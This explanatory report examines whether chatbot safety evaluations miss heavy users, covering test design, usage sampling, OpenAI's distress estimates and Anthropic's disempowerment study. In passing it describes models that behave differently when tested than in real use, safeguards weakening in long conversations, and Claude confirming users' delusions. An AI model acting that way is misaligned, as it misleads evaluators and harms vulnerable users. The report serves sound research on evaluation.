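# Do AI safety evaluations represent the heaviest users?

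## How chatbots are tested for safety, and the argument that heavy users are missed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person writes. Developers test each new model before release to see how it handles dangerous or delicate requests, and they publish many of the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, companies and governments rely partly on such tests when making major decisions about releasing models.

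Most safety tests of chatbots are short, but a small share of users talk to the same chatbot for hours a day over months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) recounts deaths that followed months of conversation with ChatGPT. Together, these facts suggest that safety tests miss the people most at risk. The argument is plausible, but it rests on several separate claims, some with much better evidence than others.

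### How a safety evaluation works

The simplest safety evaluation uses a list of messages. Testers send each message to the model, and a grader marks each reply as acceptable or not. The grader can be a person or a second language model with written instructions. The score is the percentage of acceptable replies.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests replies about suicide and self-harm using single messages with no earlier conversation. It acknowledges that judging these replies is hard because a user's intention is often ambiguous. A question about lethal doses might come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses language models to grade replies, according to an October 2025 addendum on its GPT-5 model. A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. Researchers call a fixed set of tasks a benchmark when they use it to compare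 many models. Developers report their models' scores in system cards, which describe how they trained and tested each model.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes single-turn and multi-turn safety tests. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The single-turn test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic also sends harmless messages on the same subjects to check that the model does not simply refuse everything. For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts describe an invented person's identity, goals and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that person and writes each new message in response to the last reply. A language model in this role is called a simulated user. The grader uses a rubric specific to the area of risk, and a conversation passes only if the model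 behaved appropriately throughout.

In tests on suicide and self-harm, 99.3% of single-turn replies passed, but only 60% (±14 points) of multi-turn conversations did. Those figures are for the model without a system prompt, the instructions a product places before every conversation. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, 94% (±7 points) of multi-turn conversations passed.

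Conversation length is only one of several possible explanations for the drop from 99.3% to 60%. A conversation gives the model more chances to fail than a single message does, but this cannot explain the whole gap, because at a failure rate of 0.7% per reply, about 90% of fifteen-turn conversations would still pass. The simulated users also steer the model toward a bad outcome step by step, and the two tests use different grading rules. If the margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals, they correspond to roughly fifty conversations, a small sample for judging rare failures. Anthropic also ran these tests without the extra monitoring it applies in production, so none of the figures describes exactly what customers encounter.

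In red-teaming, a group of people or an automated system plays the adversary and looks for ways to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt their approach to the system they are testing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low, since flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. Red-teaming may also miss harms from heavy use because it imitates someone who is deliberately attacking the model. A person who slides into crisis over months of late-night conversation has no such aim, and may never send a message that a red-teamer would think to write.

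### Conversations, sessions and memory

"Long use" can mean several things, and a test may include only one of them. A conversation is one chat thread, however long it stays open. A session is one unbroken stretch of use. Someone who returns to the same thread every evening for a week has one conversation and seven sessions. A single session can also contain several conversations, as when someone opens three new threads over lunch.

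The thread matters because the model uses it to compute each reply. A language model keeps no record of its own between replies, so each time the user writes, the product sends it the system prompt, the thread so far and the new message. In a single-turn test, the model gets one message and little else. Late in a real thread, it may get the same message after 200 earlier exchanges, including its own earlier concessions and praise. When a thread outgrows the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, the product has to drop or condense the older part.

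Long-term memory is a product feature that carries facts or summaries from earlier conversations into later ones. With memory switched on, a new conversation can start with notes about the user's marriage, work or religious beliefs, so even a short conversation can draw on a long history with the user.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that carry over into later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and distinguishes them from long-term memory. A test on a blank account would include neither these notes nor the user's remembered history.

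### The mix in the test and the mix in real use

Every safety test contains some mix of users, topics and conversation lengths, called its evaluation distribution. The mix that occurs when the public uses the product is called the deployment distribution.

Suppose a carmaker tests its brakes only on ten-minute trips across town. Most trips are like that, so the test represents typical use quite well. But a courier who drives the same car all day, coming down mountain roads with a full load, may find that the brakes fade after an hour of steady use. The test would not have revealed this, even with ten thousand more short trips.

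The same thing can happen with a chatbot. In an invented example, 99% of conversations are short, and 0.1% of those contain an unsafe reply. The other 1% are very long, and 10% of those contain one. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. A test made up only of short conversations would give a rate of 0.1%. That is only about a tenth of a percentage point below the overall rate, but it is a hundredth of the rate for people in long conversations, which make up about half of all conversations with an unsafe reply.

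Developers do not try to make safety tests match ordinary use, because a random sample of chats would consist mostly of harmless requests and reveal little about how a model handles the rare dangerous one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports results on challenging examples from real use, built around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The score is the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions stayed within policy, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests heavily overrepresent dangerous topics, but they can still contain very few long chat histories.

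The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The gap has other causes too. Some models, for instance, distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. The argument about heavy users concerns only the mix of people and conversations in the tests, so a developer could fix that mix and still have a model that behaves differently when tested.

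### Unsafe replies and severe harm

In this argument, severe harm means suicide and self-harm, violence against others, delusional episodes and disabling dependence. A delusional episode is a period in which a person firmly holds false beliefs despite the evidence. Dependence is disabling when chatbot use crowds out sleep, work or other people. OpenAI focuses on similar harms. In October 2025 it named psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI as the focus of its safety work on sensitive conversations, and its later work on safety summaries also covers harm to others.

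Dependence is the hardest of these to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less social contact. This is concerning, but becoming lonelier does not necessarily make someone disabled.

An unsafe reply is one that breaks the safety standard a grader applies, whether or not it does any damage. A chatbot that gives a student reckless advice about medication has failed the test even if the student ignores it. Morrin argues that people can also deteriorate without any overtly unsafe output, through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from others and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. In such a case, a grader could pass every reply.

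A grader also cannot identify the harm from the text alone. Morrin points out that two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. He proposes following the person as well as the transcript, by asking how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would still consider counterevidence, and how they slept that night.

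A rough formula helps to keep the pieces apart. The harm a person can expect from unsafe replies is approximately

number of replies × chance that a reply is unsafe × chance that an unsafe reply harms this person.

A heavy user is someone near the top of the distribution of use, whether measured by messages, time, session length or months. Heavy use measured in messages raises the first term. The second term rises if the model drifts, meaning that an unsafe reply becomes more likely as a conversation or relationship grows longer. The third is high for a vulnerable user, someone whom a given reply is more likely to harm because of illness, age, isolation or crisis. Heavy use and vulnerability can occur separately, since a programmer who works with a chatbot eight hours a day may not be vulnerable and a suicidal teenager may write only once. The formula leaves out the harm that Morrin describes,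 which comes from the use itself, so it gives a minimum estimate of harm.

### The argument in five steps

The case that evaluations miss the people most at risk runs as follows.

1. Use is very uneven: a small share of users accounts for a large share of all use.
2. Severe harm is concentrated among the heaviest users.
3. Models are less safe in long conversations, or with remembered history, than in short and fresh ones.
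4. Safety evaluations contain little use of this kind.
5. Published scores therefore understate the risk where it is greatest.

Data could confirm or refute the first four claims. The fifth is the conclusion, and it depends on all four.

If people used chatbots about equally, there would be no distinct group of heavy users for a test to miss. The companies hold usage records that can settle how equal use is.

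Premise 2 is much harder to establish. Press reports and lawsuits are not a random sample of users. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, acknowledge that the accounts of two suicides after weeks or months of intensive chatbot use do not establish causation. Distress may drive people to heavy use, in which case long hours are partly a symptom. Harm may also depend on how vulnerable users are, regardless of how many hours they spend with a chatbot. Testers would then do better to look for vulnerable users, including those who write only a few messages.

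OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) supports premise 3, acknowledging that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. If the premise is false for a given model, its score from short conversations also holds for long ones, but heavy users are still more exposed to bad replies. Someone who receives forty times as many replies will, other things equal, receive forty times as many bad ones.

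Published descriptions of testing give premise 4 considerable support, but it is also the premise most likely to go out of date. Salmani and Lewis report that existing multi-turn benchmarks usually run three to ten turns. Morrin finds that newer methods tend to settle on five, which keeps grading manageable, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. As late as November 2026, *SAFE-Teen*, a test of 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, described existing evaluations as often grading the answer to one specific question. However, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had tested replies late in long conversations and across several separate ones, in scenarios where the risk became clear only over time. If a developer routinely tests this way at realistic lengths, premise 4 is false for its models.

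The argument works only if all four premises are true of the same kind of use. A model that becomes less reliable 300 turns into a programming task supports premise 3, but it is little evidence of what happens when someone talks to a chatbot every night about whether to go on living. The conclusion is also specifically about the risk to heavy users. Scores from deliberately hard cases, such as OpenAI's, may well overstate the failure rate for the average user while understating it for the heaviest users.

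## What makes a user heavy, and how sampling counts such users

A developer who wants to include heavy users in a safety test first has to decide how to measure heavy use. People can use a chatbot heavily in several ways, and each measure selects a different group. The developer then has to choose whether to sample users, conversations or messages from real use. Depending on that choice, the heaviest 1% of users can make up 1% of the sample or more than half of it.

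### Ways of measuring heavy use

The simplest measure of heavy use is the number of messages a person sends. Others are time per day, session length, months of use, and how much the product's long-term memory contributes to the replies. The table shows five invented users, each of whom ranks first on a different measure.

| User | Messages a week | Average time a day | Longest session | Months of use | Long-term memory |
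|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent who pastes in customers' questions | 1,000 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 4 | Off |
| Novelist who reads long comments on each chapter | 140 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 6 | Off |
| Student who works through the night before an exam | 200 | 1.3 hours | 9 hours | Under 1 | Off |
| Retired teacher who asks one question every evening | 7 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 36 | Off |
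| Man going through a divorce who opens a new thread each time | 30 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 12 | A year of notes |

A developer who picked the top users by message count would select the support agent, who is probably in no danger. The man going through a divorce would look like a light user, although each of his short conversations starts with notes about the worst year of his life.

Which measure to use depends on the risk. The number of messages determines how many chances the model has to send a bad reply, while months of use and memory affect how much earlier conversation can influence each reply. For lost sleep, the time of day matters more than either. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed data from an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. Between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., young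 users of AI apps spent an average of about half a minute on them, but one averaged 84 minutes. Total daily time would not distinguish that child from one who spent the same 84 minutes after school.

Even time spent and number of messages can rank people differently. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, measured time in a four-week trial because people who type may put several questions into one message, while people who speak may ask them one by one. Counting messages would make the speaker look like the heavier user even if both had the same conversation. For a separate study of real use, the same researchers picked heavy users by their voice messages on a single day, which leaves out anyone who only types.

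To measure session length, researchers need the time of each message and a rule for how long a pause has to be before it ends a session. According to *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025), most pauses between messages in a conversation are short, but some last several days, so a single conversation can contain several sessions.

The measures can also grow at different speeds. The World Bank found that ChatGPT's traffic grew 113% in a year, with 42% more users and 50% more visits per user, while sessions doubled in length. Total time on the site therefore roughly quadrupled. Counting only users would have missed most of that growth.

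Surveys usually ask how often people use a chatbot, but frequency is a poor measure of how much they use it. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten do so daily. The daily group includes both a teenager who checks one homework answer and one who talks to a companion character all night.

Businesses sometimes measure use by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that firms in the top 10% generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. But Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of the tokens in June. An engineer can give a coding agent one instruction and leave it to write thousands of lines, so heavy token use may involve very little conversation.

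Who counts as heavy also depends on the group. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the heaviest participant averaged just under 28 minutes a day, while the heaviest user in the parental monitoring data averaged almost three hours. Results for the heaviest tenth of trial participants may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

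### Heavy, vulnerable and ill-intentioned users

Developers have to consider heavy users, vulnerable users, and people who want to use a chatbot's replies to hurt someone. A test designed for one group may reveal little about the others, but the groups overlap, and some people are hard to classify.

Fortune (2025) reported that Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness but spiralled into paranoia for around three weeks while using ChatGPT. A developer who looked only for users with a diagnosis or months of use would have missed him at the start. By the end he was clearly vulnerable, and his use of ChatGPT may have contributed to that. If this happens often, testers cannot treat vulnerability as a fixed trait that users have before their first conversation.

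Other people are vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with how much they write. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, who might have helped. A count of her messages would not have shown that she was keeping these thoughts from them.

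Many people who seek help from a chatbot do so only occasionally. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 5.4 million people, have used generative AI for mental health advice. About a third of them do so less than once a month. Asking for advice does not make someone vulnerable, and the survey did not measure diagnosed illness. Some of these occasional advice seekers may use chatbots heavily for other things, but a test built only around heavy users could miss those who don't.

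It can be just as hard to tell a heavy user from someone with bad intent. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with human review, to sort by theme what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps. They grouped the text into app-days, each covering what one person typed into one app on one day. Violence appeared on 15% of app-days, and those days had the highest word counts of any theme. It often appeared alongside sexual or romantic role-play. A boy who types thousands of words about killing may be planning an attack, or he may be writing a story with the chatbot as the villain. The researchers could not see the chatbot's replies, which would often settle the question. A developer who selected users by word count would pick up many of these cases and need a way to tell fiction from a threat.

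Someone can also be vulnerable and dangerous at once. OpenAI guides people in distress toward crisis services and other support, but takes action, including revoking access, when it detects someone who may be planning violence. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode believes his neighbours are poisoning him and asks how to stop them for good. The model should refuse to help him hurt them. But if OpenAI closes his account, it may end the only conversation in which anyone is urging him to see a doctor. A test that scores only the refusal would not measure whether he was also guided toward help.

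### How uneven use is

The heaviest of a thousand chatbot users may send fifty times as many messages as the average user and account for a noticeable share of the total. By contrast, the tallest of a thousand adults is perhaps a fifth taller than average and makes almost no difference to the group's total height. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values become rare only slowly. Strictly, this means that the share of people above a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that heavy tails are characteristic of human activity on social media.

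The parental monitoring data suggest that young people's chatbot use is similarly uneven. Of the 6,488 children and teenagers in the first study by Maheux and colleagues, 2,072 used AI apps. Their median use was 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) a day, and their mean was 2.37 minutes. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, about 3.5% of the group's total time.

The published quartiles and mean also show that the heaviest quarter of users accounted for at least 88% of all the time spent. The lightest quarter spent at most 0.04 minutes a day, the next quarter at most 0.18 and the third at most 0.84. Together, these three quarters contributed no more than 0.27 minutes to the mean of 2.37.

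These figures come from families who chose to install a monitoring app, so they may not represent all young Americans. The app relied mainly on keystrokes, so it probably missed much of the time users spent reading replies. It is also unclear how well the pattern applies to adults.

The evidence on other groups is similar but less detailed. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of browsing records in which AI sites made up about 1% of students' website visits, and a small number of students accounted for most of the AI traffic. The gap looks smaller at work. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that employees at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee. But most of the people this argument is about would be well above the 95th percentile.

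The claim that ChatGPT use is very uneven is well supported, but it is hard to find out how many hours the top 1% of adult users spend on it in their own time, which would be the most useful number. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 each, but the average could be the same whether almost everyone sent 26 or most people sent five and a few sent thousands. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) compares message volumes by age, gender and country, but does not show how much individuals write.

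### Who appears in a random sample

When use is this uneven, the unit of sampling matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in three groups.

| Group | Users | Messages per user each week | Total messages | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 90% | 24% |
| Regular | 90 | 100 | 9,000 | 9% | 24% |
| Heavy | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 53% |

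If a researcher picks users at random, heavy users make up about 1% of the sample. A sample of 100 users would include one heavy user on average, and about a third of such samples would include none. If the researcher picks messages at random instead, users are represented in proportion to how many messages they send, so about 53% of the sampled messages come from the ten heavy users.

When researchers sample conversations, the heavy users' share of the sample depends on how people divide their messages into conversations. Suppose each light user has five conversations a week, each regular user has twenty, and the ten heavy users send 20,000 messages in total. If the heavy users stay in long threads and have ten conversations each, they account for 100 of 6,400 conversations, or 1.6%. If they instead start a new thread every five messages, they have 400 conversations each and account for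 39%. A sample of conversations may therefore include very few of the heavy users who stay in long threads, the users for whom long conversations matter most.

A simple formula shows how strongly a sample of messages leans toward heavy users. Let *n* be the number of messages a user sends in a week, and let E[ ] stand for the average over all users. A user's chance of being the sender of a random message is proportional to *n*, so each user's own *n* has to be weighted by *n* again. The average weekly use of the person behind a random message is

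E[*n*²] / E[*n*].

In the example, E[*n*] is 38 and E[*n*²] is 40,990, so E[*n*²]/E[*n*] is about 1,079 messages a week. The median user sends 10. This ratio equals the mean plus the variance-to-mean ratio, so it is easy to calculate from published figures.

The formula works for time as well as messages. In the first study by Maheux and colleagues, mean use was 2.37 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 10.55, so a randomly chosen minute of use came, on average, from a person with about 49 minutes of use a day. The heaviest users strongly affect this average, and removing the single heaviest of the 2,072 users lowers it to about 45 minutes.

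In their second study, Maheux and colleagues report a median of 6 messages per app-day, a mean of 44.5 and a standard deviation of 116.7. A random message therefore came from an app-day with about 351 messages on average. A researcher who read random messages from this data would mostly read excerpts from very busy days.

A random sample of messages includes many from heavy users, but it leaves out each message's history. Without that history, a grader can't tell whether "OK, I'll do it tonight" refers to a job application or to suicide. The missing history may not matter much when studying what people ask chatbots about. But to judge whether the model replied safely, a grader may need the previous 200 turns and whatever the product remembered from last month.

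Drawing a larger sample does not help much. If a researcher drew 1,000 of the 38,000 messages in the example, each heavy user would appear about 53 times, or about once in every 38 of their messages. The sample would show that these people write a lot, but it would miss most of the steps by which a conversation went wrong. In a product the size of ChatGPT, the gaps are far larger. A sample of one million messages from 18 billion would include, on average, about a tenth of a message from someone who sent 2,000 that week.

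Descriptions of published usage data do not always make the sampling unit clear. The abstract of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) refers to a representative sample of conversations, but the introduction describes the primary sample as a random selection of messages. OpenAI also bases its regularly updated public usage data, which run to September 2026, on a sample of messages. Such data can track topics well, but a developer could not build a test of long-term use from isolated messages.

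On some products a researcher could also sample characters, the personas that users talk to. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that 1.6% of the characters in its data accounted for over 80% of interactions. A tester who picked characters at random would mostly get ones that few people use. This does not show how uneven use is across people, though, because a popular character might have a million visitors who each stay for two minutes.

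### OpenAI's estimates per user and per message

Whether a study counts users or messages also affects its estimate of how common distress is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate figures for each.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide (definitions differ) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
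| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user figures into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but its May 2026 account of its work on sensitive conversations gave no new percentages. STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* still used the October 2025 figures in April 2026.

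The user figures are higher because one relevant message or conversation is enough to count a person for the week, while all their messages about recipes and spreadsheets still count toward the total number of messages. If both figures use the same definition, then

share of messages ÷ share of users = flagged messages per flagged user ÷ average messages per user.

For psychosis or mania, the left side is one seventh, which at 26 messages per user a week gives about four flagged messages for each flagged user. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true number could be from about two to six. For emotional attachment, the same calculation gives about five.

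OpenAI's figures do not show whether people in distress write less than others, or whether signs of distress are more common among heavy users. The ratio would be the same whether a flagged user with four worrying messages sent 10 messages that week or 1,000.

The calculation does not work for suicide, because the user and message figures measure different things. OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For messages, it also counted implicit signs and suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide without necessarily planning it). Some of the flagged messages therefore probably came from people outside the 0.15% of users it counted.

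Detecting unsafe conversations is another problem. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system finds). To find enough unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false alarms. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

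Suppose that 100 of a million messages show real signs of psychosis, and that a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are real. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.11%, when the true rate is 0.01%. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. A detector that sees only a later conversation may also miss warning signs in an earlier one, because the later conversation can look benign, as OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026.

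False alarms also affect heavy users far more than light ones. If this detector's errors are independent, a healthy person who sends 10 messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. For someone who sends 2,000, the chance is about 86%. Phang and colleagues point out a similar bias in their study, where one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. Without such a correction, heavy users would appear to be in distress more often than light users even if both groups were in distress equally often.

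## What platform-wide usage studies show

Message counts can identify a chatbot's heaviest users, but researchers have to examine the conversations to learn whether those users are in trouble. To protect users' privacy and cover millions of chats, they have language models read the conversations and pass on only labels or summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this method on a very large scale. OpenAI's researchers followed individual users and found that a few accounted for much of the emotional use. Anthropic's researchers looked for more serious problems but examined each conversation separately.

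### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined their four-week trial with an analysis of real use. For the analysis, they searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for affective cues, meaning signs that emotion played a real part in the exchange. They did this with classifiers, each a language model that checked for one cue, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

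The researchers used 25 classifiers in two stages. Five checked each conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or possible dependence. The other 20 looked for specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot, and ran only if the first stage had found a related theme. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels.

The researchers looked for heavy users in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day joined the heavy group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of voice users. The heavy group triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered a few classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

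These averages hide large differences among heavy users. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most cues, most of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and a few users triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

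Everyone in that analysis was a heavy user, so heavy use does not always involve emotional use. A developer who tested heavy voice users as a single group might mostly be testing people who practise a language or ask for facts. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group of users may not show up in a platform-wide average or sample.

The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Among the roughly 400 heavy users who answered the survey and had enough English conversations to analyse, those who called ChatGPT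 a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

The researchers checked whether people changed by fitting a straight line to the daily share of conversations with a given cue for each user with at least 14 days of use. For most users, the share stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives, such as a bereavement, caused the increases.

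These trends are harder to interpret because people joined the heavy group only after an extremely busy day, so the study missed how they became heavy users. If people's busiest days are also their most emotional, some decline afterwards is likely even if the person hasn't changed.

The results may not apply to people who type, either. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. All of this data dates from late 2024, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

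### The four-week trial

Conversation logs do not record how lonely people feel or how often they see their friends, so the same team ran a 28-day randomised controlled trial. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

The study's nine conditions combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of task. One version used text, one had a neutral voice and one had a more engaging voice. Some participants received personal topics, some received impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which covers signs of addiction such as loss of control.

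Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in more detail in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. These advantages shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice.

More time spent was associated with worse outcomes in all the conditions. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total use, the top tenths had become more dependent on the chatbot, had less contact with other people, and had increased their problematic use. The relationship was fairly weak, however. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between participants.

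The trial does not show that heavy use caused these changes. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants a version of ChatGPT and what to talk about, but participants chose how long to spend beyond the daily minimum. Someone who was already withdrawing from friends might talk to ChatGPT more and see even less of those friends by the end of the month, even if the chatbot had no effect. Participants who began with less social contact did use it slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start, but this cannot account for events during the trial, such as a break-up in the second week.

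The starting scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, so the results don't include any change during that week.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

To test heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for ten minutes a day and others for two hours. This would be hard to justify to an ethics board if the researchers suspected that two hours were harmful. The existing trial shifted people's time a little, with those given the engaging voice averaging 6.16 minutes a day and those given text averaging 4.35. But the two groups also had very different experiences of the chatbot, so a difference in their outcomes would not show the effect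 of time alone.

Another problem is that about 61% of those recruited did not complete the study. The results understate the harm if people who felt worse were more likely to leave, but may overstate it if people who were doing well got bored and left.

### Why long conversations attract more flags

In the trial, the more specific classifiers checked each message separately and flagged the whole conversation if any message was flagged. Heavy users tended to have longer conversations, which gave more chances for a false alarm, so these users could look more emotional than they were.

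Phang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving each conversation an adjusted score. Suppose the classifier has checked *N* messages in a conversation and flagged *m* of them. The adjusted score is the chance of finding at least one flagged message among *K* messages drawn at random:

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. When *K* is 10, a 100-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.10, instead of 1 under the original rule. With five flagged messages, it scores about 0.42. Conversations with fewer than *K* messages keep their original score of 0 or 1.

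After this adjustment, the heaviest participants scored lower relative to the others, but people who spent more time still triggered the classifiers more often. False alarms in long conversations therefore do not seem to explain the whole pattern.

The adjustment would detect emergencies poorly because it treats correct and mistaken flags alike. If someone mentions a suicide plan once in a hundred messages, that conversation also scores 0.10. A safety team would do better to keep the original rule and check the flagged messages more carefully.

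The researchers tested the adjustment only on the trial. For the 3 million conversations on the platform, each classifier read the whole conversation at once, so errors could not build up message by message as they could in the trial. A long conversation still contains more text that a classifier might misread, and the adjustment does not measure how often that happened.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

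*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values.

In one of the researchers' examples, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it. Or, short of time, she might submit a chatbot-written public comment that does not express her view. The researchers measured the potential for such outcomes because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards.

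The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without showing them to staff. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to Claude. Finally, Claude grouped similar cases and wrote a summary of each group.

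| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs ("reality distortion") | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in software development | Under 1% |

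The 8% figure is much higher than 0.076% partly because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds of disempowerment. Comparing topics is more informative. Software development made up about 40% of all the conversations, so an overall average is a poor guide to conversations with people who ask Claude whether to leave a partner.

Severe reality distortion includes cases in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief, for example by agreeing that the government was plotting against the user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion.

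These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the larger model.

Some conversations showed signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since many people would never return to tell Claude what happened.

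In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because the user did not know it was false. It was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values.

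A developer who relied on ratings to find harmful conversations could therefore miss some of the worst. Training on such ratings could make these conversations more common. But the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

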